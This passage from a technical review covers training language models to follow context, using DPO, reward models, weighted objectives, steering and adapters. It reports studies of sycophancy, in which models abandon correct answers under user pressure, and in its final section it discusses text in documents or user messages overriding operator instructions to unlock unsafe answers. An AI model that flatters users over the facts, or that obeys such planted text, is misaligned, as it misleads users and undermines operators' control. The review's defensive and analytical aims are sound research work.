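| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
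| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

Profiles inferred from 32 choices gave about 85% of the improvement from the true profiles. The benefit was largest for users whose tastes went against the model's defaults. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 76.4% for one of them, but only from 53.0% to 60.5% for another. Real users would probably need more choices, because they are less consistent than simulated users, and here the same model both simulated the users and wrote the profiles.

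### From a score to a policy

A reward model only scores responses. To change what a chatbot writes, a developer can use those scores for RLHF. At each training step, the chatbot writes several responses to a prompt that contains a question and a context. The reward model scores the responses given that context, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. A technical answer gets a high score if the prompt says the reader is an immunologist, but a low one if the reader is a child.

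The main advantage is that the developer does not need a labelled pair for every context. *DDO-RM* (2026) points out that a policy trainer can reuse a reward model's score across whatever responses the policy generates. The reward model can also score a response under a system prompt that no annotator has seen, though perhaps less accurately. Sampling also helps with likelihood displacement. If training moves probability from A to a bad answer outside the original pair, that answer will start to appear among the samples and get a low score.

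However, the policy has little reason to follow an instruction that barely changes the reward model's scores.

*RewardAnything* (2025) presents a different kind of context-aware reward model. It reads a principle in plain language, together with the prompt and several responses, and writes out its reasoning, scores and ranking. Its developers trained the reward model itself by reinforcement learning, rewarding evaluations that reflected the principle. People can check the written reasoning, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its scores, and it takes longer to generate than a single number.

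A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use the score to choose among its responses. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Gallego tried this with Mistral-Nemo-12B before and after DPO on his mirrored style prompts, using a language model with the relevant rubric as the judge. The tuned model scored higher at every N, so it needed fewer samples to reach a given score. Selection can therefore supplement DPO training. Gallego used the same judge for selection and evaluation, so the results probably exaggerate the benefit of drawing more samples.

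Direct comparisons with DPO are scarce. *WildReward* (2026) used reward models to guide DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the offline version, the policy wrote four responses per prompt before training. In the online version, the current policy wrote eight per prompt during training. Offline DPO produced almost no improvement on general benchmarks, while the online results led the researchers to recommend that future work test reward models with online DPO. This supports using fresh samples, though the online version also had twice as many responses to choose from. The benchmarks did not include preference reversals.

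*CARL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to planning problems with constraints, adding a reward for taking the constraints into account. One of its DPO baselines uses rejected responses that the model wrote without seeing the constraints. This is an easy way to make pairs that isolate context use, because the rejected plan shows what the model does without the constraints. None of these experiments trains one policy with DPO and another with a context-aware reward model on the same mirrored pairs, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning would improve context following over DPO.

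### Context as a set of weights

Some preferences vary by degree. A user may want an answer that is mostly plain but somewhat precise, and can express this as weights on two objectives. For objectives with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the combined reward is

$$r_w(x,y) = w\, r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\, r_2(x,y)$$

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) trains a policy for this combined reward. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, explain how it works. Developers first train a reward model on the second objective. They then train the policy on preference pairs labelled for the first, with the loss

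$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{w}\big[m - (1-w)\,m_2\big]\right)$$

where $m$ is the policy's margin and $m_2$ is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. With plentiful labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals the true difference on the first objective, $\Delta_1$. Solving for the margin gives

$$m = w\,\Delta_1 + (1-w)\,m_2$$

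so the policy learns the weighted combination.

Suppose response B beats A by 2 points on technical precision, and A beats B by 3 points on ease of reading. With weight $w$ on precision and $1-w$ on ease of reading, B's margin over A is $2w - 3(1-w) = 5w - 3$. The policy favours A at $w = 0.2$, where the margin is −2, and B at $w = 0.8$, where it is +1. The preference reverses at $w = 0.6$.

MODPO trains a separate model for each weight, so choosing a weight means choosing a model rather than changing the prompt. Tsoi and Dönmez also list two related methods. Directional preference alignment uses a reward with several components and a direction that represents how the user values each one. Rewards-in-Context puts the desired balance into the prompt as numbers, so one model can serve many balances. However, that model must learn to use the numbers, so it could ignore them as it might any other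 context.

Tsoi and Dönmez investigated which objectives need an adjustable weight. One of their measures is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs on which two objectives favour different responses. They used HelpSteer, a human-scored dataset, to train MODPO models based on Llama-2-7B, with helpfulness as the first objective.

| Second objective | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved |
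|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | 20.2% | Two of five |
| Longer responses | 22.6% | Only $w = 0.9$ |
| Shorter responses | 77.4% | None |

A length control gives users a real choice, but a control for trading helpfulness against correctness would be nearly useless here, because one model can improve both.

The pattern did not hold on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had assigned the scores. Honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness conflicted with helpfulness on only 16% to 19% of pairs, but no model improved both objectives at any weight. The trained models had started writing very long, repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with limits on repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, more in line with the low conflict rates. The apparent trade-off therefore came at least partly from how the models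 generated text. All these results come from single training runs of older 7-billion-parameter models, and another reward model judged the answers.

Developers can avoid training a model for every weight by blending two they already have. To reach a weight of 0.3, for instance, they can average the parameters of the models trained at 0.2 and 0.4. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, blending roughly halved the average error in harmlessness compared with using the nearest trained model, and left the error in helpfulness about the same. Neither method reliably matched a model trained directly at the desired weight.

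Another limitation of weights is that they always reward having more of something. Suppose three answers are scored on precision and ease of reading, and get (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1). If the weights sum to 1, the middle answer always gets a total of 0.45, while one of the others gets at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the middle answer. A user who wants a moderate amount of each needs a target instead.

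Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, use targets of this kind. A language model scores each candidate response on every attribute, and the system picks the response whose scores are closest to the user's target. The system can reuse the same scores for all 3,125 possible targets (five attributes at five levels each). The method needs no training, but it can only choose among existing responses.

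### Context learned from past choices

Users may not know their weights or be able to describe their tastes, so several methods infer them from earlier choices. Gallego summarises three such methods in his review of related work.

Variational preference learning turns a user's past rankings into a latent variable, a short list of numbers that the reward model receives as extra input. P-RLHF computes a similar list, called a user embedding, and gives it to the language model as a soft prompt. A soft prompt consists of vectors that take the place of word tokens, so it need not correspond to any readable sentence.

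Reward feature models are closer to MODPO. They learn a set of features $\phi(x,y)$ from many people's comparisons and then fit a weight vector $w_h$ for each user $h$. The probability that the user prefers one response to another is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, h) = \sigma\big(w_h \cdot [\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)]\big)$$

Suppose training has found two features. A scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, while B scores 0 on the first and 1.5 on the second. A teacher with weights of 1 and 0.2 prefers A by 1.7 points. A pharmacist with weights of 0.1 and 1.5 prefers B by 2.05 points. Because the features stay fixed, a new user's choices only have to determine a few weights. But a learned feature may not correspond to anything with a name, such as "technical".

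Few-shot preference optimisation puts examples of the user's past choices into the prompt and trains the model to predict the user's next choice. These examples are ordinary context, so the model may ignore them if most users in the training data choose the same response.

Gallego points out that latent representations may be harder to interpret and control than written descriptions. The profiles that Pitis and colleagues inferred from choices are text, so a user could read and correct them. This matters when the current request differs from past ones. For example, an immunologist whose history favours technical answers may want to explain vaccines to her ten-year-old daughter. She can tell either kind of system about her daughter, but with a latent representation she cannot see how strongly her history will still push the answer towards technical language.

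### Prompts, steering vectors and DPO adapters

The cheapest way to supply context is to write it into the prompt of an existing model. Activation steering is another option that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer runs the model on contrasting examples, such as plain and technical answers, and subtracts the average internal activations of one group from those of the other. The result is a direction $d$, and software adds a multiple of it to the model's hidden state $h$ while the model writes:

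$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A third option is to train a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model, for each setting.

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) compared all three. They used 152 people's answers to a questionnaire that measures 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for others. Their test questions were requests for advice in situations where values conflict. For each question, a language model rated how relevant each value was. The system multiplied each rating by the value's importance to the user and selected the two highest-scoring values as targets.

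Each adapter learns one value through DPO, using pairs in which the chosen response expresses that value and the rejected one does not. Because every pair favours the same value, the adapter can learn to prefer it regardless of context. This is harmless here because the software handles context by choosing which adapters to attach.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Value match is the rank correlation between the user's priorities and the values that a language model found in the response. A second model scored the quality of the reasoning from 1 to 5.

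| Method | Value match | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| User's demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| DPO adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and DPO adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

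DPO adapters alone matched users' values no better than a well-chosen prompt. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, plausibly because the prompt specifies which values matter in the situation, while the adapters weaken the model's default preferences. Selecting two relevant values also worked better than supplying all 19.

These scores probably make the targeted methods look somewhat better than they are, because the same classifier picked the target values and determined which values counted in the evaluation. When human raters judged how strongly the targeted values came through, prompting with selected values raised the score only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not run this check on the adapters. However, human raters scored the reasoning higher than the automatic judge did, giving the combination of prompt and adapters 3.88.

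In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to make models put less weight on one value at a time, and got much weaker results from DPO than from their own method. Their method fine-tunes the model to give low ratings to survey statements about that value, such as "I am always eager to set high standards", while keeping its other ratings the same. For DPO, they used pairs of statements that affirm or oppose a value. They tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute.

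The table shows how far the models' verdicts moved in the expected direction. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from the opposite verdict to the expected one counts as a gain of 10.

| Method | Falcon3 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on survey ratings | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |
| DPO | 1.13 | −3.59 | 0.29 |
| Activation steering (better of two versions) | 0.09 | 0.96 | 1.18 |

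The training data may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained and tested their adapters on advice, whereas Nie and colleagues trained on survey statements and tested on verdicts about disputes. Nie and colleagues' DPO data also reversed the preference for only one value in ten, so a policy that always preferred the affirming statement would order roughly nine pairs in ten correctly, as can happen when the context rarely changes which response is preferred. Nie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

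Activation steering has a further problem when a user wants several things at once. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) found that directions for different values often overlap, so steering towards one value also moves the model towards others. If two directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.8, adding one unit of the first also adds 0.8 units along the second.

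They correct for this with the matrix $G$ of inner products between directions. If $w$ lists the strengths the user wants, the system uses $\alpha = G^{-1}w$. In the example with two directions, a request for one unit of the first and none of the second gives

$$\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 \\ -2.22 \end{pmatrix}$$

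The resulting change has length 1 along the first direction and 0 along the second.

This correction is exact for the hidden state, but its effect on the text was modest. On questions about climate policy, judges found that the steered answer emphasised the target value more than the unsteered one in 56.8% of comparisons, up from 55.2% without the correction. The figure for the other values fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from less spillover onto other values, and control over the target value remained weak.

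Measuring such small changes is difficult. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value. For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value. Having the models rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%. Results based on one model's ratings, such as Poole and Jahanbakhsh's main results, may reflect how that particular model identifies values in writing.

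### Choosing between the approaches

The approaches differ in what they ask of the user and in how easily anyone can check the setting.

| Approach | What the user supplies | What developers train | Extra cost at run time | How easy it is to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware reward model | A written instruction or profile | The reward model, and usually the policy | None after reinforcement learning; N responses and scores with best-of-N | The context is readable, but a bare score has no explanation |
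| Weights over objectives | A number for each objective | One model per weight with MODPO; one for all weights with Rewards-in-Context | Little | The numbers are visible, but their effect needs testing |
| Past choices | Comparisons between responses | User embeddings or reward features | Little once the system has inferred the user's tastes | Poor for embeddings, good for a written profile |
| Prompting | A written instruction or questionnaire answers | Nothing | A longer prompt | The full setting is readable |
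| Activation steering | Strengths or questionnaire answers | Nothing, but they must compute directions | A small addition to the hidden state | The strengths are visible, but spillover is not |
| DPO adapters | A choice of setting or questionnaire answers | One adapter per setting | Loading and combining adapters | The active adapters are visible, but not what they learned |

For the vaccine question, the natural first step is to add a sentence identifying the reader. This takes almost no effort, and the developer can check whether the answers change. If they don't, a context-aware reward model or mirrored pairs can teach the policy to respond to such sentences. Weights suit qualities that vary by degree and recur across many questions, such as length, but they describe a reader poorly because someone would still have to decide which weights suit a ten-year-old. Adapters make most sense for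 a few settings that many users share, because each new adapter needs its own training data.

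## Does the learned conditioning carry over to new instructions, and when should a model resist its context?

Mirrored pairs are worth using only if the model also follows instructions it did not see in training. But a model that readily changes its answers to fit the context may also do so when the context is false or irrelevant.

### Four kinds of new instruction

An instruction can differ from the training data in several ways:

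| What is new | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Vaccines, for a ten-year-old | Tides, for a ten-year-old |
| The wording of the context | "The reader is ten years old" | "The reader is in the fifth year of school" |
| The context | A ten-year-old and an immunologist | A journalist on a deadline |
| The combination | "The reader is ten" and "use bullet points", in separate prompts | Both in one prompt |

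A model could apply twelve trained system prompts to any question and still fail on a thirteenth, so good results on new questions are weak evidence that it can follow new system prompts.

For DPO on text, the best evidence concerns new contexts. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) started from ordinary preference pairs. For each response, they had Llama-3.1 405B write a one-sentence persona of a user who would prefer it, such as someone who likes short, direct answers. They added these personas to the data and trained Llama-3.1 8B on it with DPO. A DPO model trained without personas adapted badly when given one at test time. It suggested hiring a bartender to a user who doesn't drink and gave ten ideas to a user who wanted a short list.

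Training with personas helped most with less common tastes, improving personalisation by an average of 66% on personas inferred from rejected responses. Eight people then wrote 144 personas, rated both models' answers, and found that the model trained with personas met their needs better. The group was small, but its personas were new in content, wording and authorship.

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested few-shot preference optimisation on new users. This method puts a user's past choices into the prompt. They trained a model on synthetic users with losses such as IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the difference in log ratios towards a fixed value instead of letting it grow. The model's answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time for synthetic users and 70% for real people, so training on synthetic preferences can help real users.

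A new user is not always a new context, though. In *POPI* (2025), which also trains with DPO, every training and test example belongs to a different user. One of its datasets has explanations at only five levels of education, so a new user shares a level with many users in the training data. Another dataset uses varied personas and is a stricter test of whether the training carries over to new contexts.

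New combinations are easiest to define when the context is a set of numerical weights. *One Model for All* (2026) tested a trained model on four random, unseen sets of weights and reports that it produced a range of suitable trade-offs. The training data included the extremes, where one objective has all the weight, so the test measured interpolation between known settings and did not introduce a new objective.

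For written requirements, the closest equivalent is the RPO results of Huang and colleagues, because every SysBench prompt combines several requirements. Llama-3.1 8B satisfied 80.6% of individual requirements after DPO and 83.1% after RPO. The share of replies that satisfied every requirement rose more, from 66.7% to 71.3%. But if the model meets or misses each requirement independently, the improvement on single requirements would by itself account for about 4 of those 4.6 points, so these figures are little evidence of a separate skill at combining requirements.

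Paraphrases are the least studied case. *RMGAP* reworded its requests, but it tested existing models and did not train any on the original wording. None of the training experiments here rewords a trained instruction without changing its meaning and measures how much of the effect remains.

### How one-sided training weakens instruction-following

A context-free preference can carry over to new questions too. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, favour different actions. They trained models to favour the same value every time, with no instruction about which to apply. They then instructed each model to answer according to one value and then the other. A question counted as a success only if the model followed both instructions, which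 required it to reverse its trained preference.

The models were highly steerable before training, but as training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, even on questions about work and family, two topics held out of training. One-sided data makes the context-free part of the margin grow until it outweighs the model's existing response to the instruction. Ordinary preference data is much less one-sided, so it probably reduces steerability less.

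The models also became worse at identifying which answer expressed a given value. Dierking and colleagues took copies of Llama-3.1 that had almost completely lost this ability and fine-tuned them on identification questions alone. Both identification and instruction-following rose from near zero to over 90% on held-out questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default. The identification prompts closely resemble the instruction-following tests, which may explain part of the recovery. Still, the result suggests that a developer can give a model a strong default without permanently preventing it from following other instructions.

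### One pair of responses under four contexts

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, studied contexts that a model should resist. One of their questions asks for the fuel cost of a return trip to a town 200 km away, in a car that uses 6 litres per 100 km, at 2 dollars per litre. The right answer is 48 dollars. A model that forgets the return journey gets 24. Their method, SCOPE, trains on pairs of this form:

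| Context | Added text | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 48 | 24 |
| Misleading | The official key gives 24 | 48 | 24 |
| Correct | The official key gives 48 | 48 | 24 |
| Irrelevant | The solutions leave this entry blank | 48 | 24 |

In mirrored pairs the label changes with the context, but here it never does. SCOPE builds the data in four steps:

1. The model answers 5,000 training questions, both without added context and with a misleading one.
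2. Where the misleading context led to a complete but wrong answer, that answer becomes the rejected response.
3. The chosen response is the model's own correct answer to the clean question. If no usable one exists, the model tries again with a private note meant to elicit a correct answer. Filters remove answers that mention the note.
4. Each pair becomes four examples, one per context, and the four contexts have equal weight in the ordinary DPO loss.

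This produced 1,393 pairs for Qwen3-4B and 2,360 for Llama-3.2-3B. Sun and colleagues tested the models on MIST, a benchmark of 1,000 other questions, each in all four contexts. The table gives accuracy in each context and the flip rate. Of the questions a model answers correctly without context, the flip rate is the share it gets wrong with the misleading context.

| Model and training | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Flip rate |
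|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 17.4% |
| DPO, misleading contexts only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
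| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| DPO, misleading contexts only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

SCOPE cut the flip rate by about half for Qwen and a third for Llama. A fixed warning that the context may be unreliable achieved most of that reduction without training, lowering Qwen's rate from 35.0% to 18.3%. SCOPE's clearer advantage is that accuracy did not fall in any of the other contexts.

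The Llama model trained only on misleading contexts answered 70.9% of questions correctly with no hint, but only 56.4% with a hint that gave the right answer. In its training data the chosen response always contradicted the context, so the model could fit every pair by learning to contradict the context. Adding pairs with correct contexts penalises that habit.

Sun and colleagues call the result selective trust. I think this overstates it. Before training, a correct hint raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.6 points and Llama's by 9.0. After SCOPE, it raised them by 3.1 and 8.0. The models kept most of the benefit of good context but did not learn to get more out of it. They could hardly have learned this from the labels, which mark the same response as preferred in every context. For Qwen, 94% of the chosen responses were also answers the model had produced without help.

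The ablations for Qwen, from one training run each, are:

| Training pairs | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four contexts | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Without correct contexts | 93.1% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 15.7% |
| Without irrelevant contexts | 93.8% | 79.6% | 96.9% | 16.6% |
| Without clean prompts | 93.4% | 79.1% | 97.1% | 17.0% |
| Unmatched, random pairs | 92.4% | 72.7% | 97.7% | 23.6% |

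Matching the pairs matters most, since using unmatched pairs raised the flip rate by 7.3 points. Removing the correct contexts lowered clean accuracy slightly more than removing the clean prompts did, so the results do not show that each type of pair protects its own condition.

These results are for new questions under familiar kinds of context. Sun and colleagues also ran three outside tests, each with 300 questions, that add new kinds of context. On maths problems with irrelevant sentences, SCOPE raised Llama's score from 80.7% to 90.7%, although training on misleading contexts alone raised it to 90.0%. On a test of sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, SCOPE hardly changed how often the models followed the user's stated belief. The rate stayed at 18.0% for Qwen and went from 14.3% to 14.0% for Llama. Resistance to one style of misleading context evidently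 does not guarantee resistance to another, since SCOPE had lowered Qwen's flip rate on MIST's own user-belief contexts from 14.3% to 6.8%.

Larger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. GPT-5.5 had the lowest flip rate of the models tested, at 10.5%. It never changed its answer to match a user's stated belief but followed a misleading retrieved document 25.5% of the time.

### Training on opinions can change answers about facts

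Some training data is meant to make a model take a side, as in group alignment, which adapts a model to answer as a demographic group would. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of group alignment with American survey data for 13 groups, including Democrats and Republicans. In each preference pair, the chosen reply argues for the group's most common answer to a survey question, and the rejected reply argues for a different one.

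The comparison covers three methods on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Prompting names the group in the system prompt. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each train a separate adapter for each group, the former on the chosen replies and the latter on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. The trained models receive no information about the group at test time, so the preferences they learn don't depend on the prompt naming the group.

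The table averages the results over all models and groups. The two right-hand columns come from factual questions. One shows how much accuracy a model loses when the user doubts the right answer or suggests a wrong one. The other shows the share of questions on which the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user asked "Are you sure?"

| Method | Match with the group's usual answer | Accuracy lost to misleading beliefs | Correct answers abandoned |
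|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 40.9% | 4.1 points | 13.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 7.6 points | 13.7% |
| DPO | 47.1% | 5.1 points | 12.2% |

The untrained models matched the group's usual answer 39.8% of the time, so naming the group barely helped. DPO matched it most often and lost less accuracy to misleading beliefs than supervised fine-tuning did. About three quarters of that difference in lost accuracy comes from one model, Olmo 3, and on Llama-3.1 DPO lost more than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning also used twice the learning rate, which could make its side effects larger. DPO lost more accuracy to misleading beliefs than prompting did on all four models.

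These figures compare the methods with each other and do not show how much sycophancy each one added. Compared with the untrained models, sycophancy rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on the group and the measure. For example, Llama-3.1 abandoned a correct answer on 18.5% of questions after DPO on Democrats' opinions and on 25.3% after DPO on Republicans' opinions. The other three models also abandoned correct answers more often after DPO on Republicans' opinions. Zhao and colleagues trained each adapter only once, so chance may explain some of the gap, but training on opinions seems to have affected how readily the models abandoned correct answers.

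Putting the group in the prompt during training might contain this effect. The Democrat and Republican datasets have the same questions with the labels swapped, so one model could train on both, pairing the two versions of each question. Zhao and colleagues did not try this.

### Why the labels have to draw the line

Context may legitimately change an answer's tone, depth and priorities. For example, a model can explain vaccines in plain terms to a child and in technical terms to an immunologist. If a user writes that vaccines give people the disease on purpose, the reply might address that worry first, but it should not present the claim as true.

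Context can also be evidence, and then it may change the facts in an answer. Another MIST question is whether a 68-minute flight connection meets an airline's 60-minute minimum. The right answer is "yes", but a notice raising the minimum to 75 minutes would change it to "no". The traveller in the question would also like ten minutes for coffee, which could affect advice on which flight to book but not whether the connection meets the minimum.

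DPO's loss contains no information about which of these changes are legitimate. Take two contexts with margins $a + b$ and $a - b$, where $a$ is the context-free part. If the labels reverse, as for the two readers, the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(b + a) - \log\sigma(b - a)\big]$$

If the same response should win in both contexts, as in SCOPE, the loss is the same expression with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Training reduces the original loss by making the preference depend on the context, and the swapped loss by making the preference independent of it. Both work equally well whether the answer is true or false. A loss that rewards any difference between contexts, such as IOPO's, could harm a model trained on SCOPE's pairs, because it would reward the model for being less sure of the right answer when the context is misleading.

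So the developer has to supply the distinction when labelling. For the vaccine question, let F be the false claim. A dataset could contain:

| Context | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The reader is ten years old | A (plain) | B (technical) |
| The reader is an immunologist | B (technical) | A (plain) |
| The user believes F | A | F |
| A leaflet states F | A | F |
| An accurate leaflet | A | F |
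| A leaflet about parking at the clinic | A | F |

An annotator who asks only which response the user would like best may choose F for the user who believes it. It is safer to reject false responses first and then choose the best fit among the rest. Balepur and colleagues similarly left out deliberately harmful or inaccurate responses before inferring personas, because explaining a preference for one would mean describing someone who, for instance, likes misleading people.

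This order of judgement works only where there is a fact to check. Many survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans have no single correct answer, so a developer has to decide whether the model should take the user's side, present several views or decline to choose.

### Who may change safety-related behaviour

For a safety setting, it also matters who supplied the context. Three parties usually contribute: the company that trains the model, the operator that builds a product on it and writes the system prompt, and the user. Retrieved documents add text from people who have no authority over the model. Sun and colleagues note that attacks in which such text overrides the operator's instructions have motivated explicit instruction hierarchies, which rank the sources of instructions.

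In a typical hierarchy, the training company sets limits that nobody else can remove, the operator can adjust behaviour within them, and the user can adjust whatever the operator leaves open. For example, a museum operating a model might make plain answers the default, and a visiting immunologist could then ask for more detail. If the museum requires plain answers, the model should refuse that request. The model should not present a false claim about vaccines as true, even if the museum or the visitor tells it to.

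Even when instructions are ranked, the model must still work out what each one covers. Dierking and colleagues cite the August 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, as one way to guide a model without retraining it. They point out that following a specification requires identifying which of its rules applies.

Preference pairs could teach a model to prioritise some sources of instructions over others, but only if the preferred response depends on the source. Gallego's adjustable safety training, for example, swapped the preferred and rejected responses according to the system prompt. To stop users from getting uncensored answers in the same way, a developer could add pairs in which the sentence permitting such answers appears in the user's message or in a document, and the safe response is preferred. Without such pairs, the model might follow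 the sentence wherever it appears.

Even a model that ranks its sources perfectly cannot check what they claim. A user who falsely claims to be an immunologist gets a vaccine answer that is hard to read, which does little harm. If the same claim unlocked instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen, the harm could be severe. In such settings, the operator can verify the user's credentials when the user creates an account and have its software write the result into the system prompt, where the user cannot edit it.
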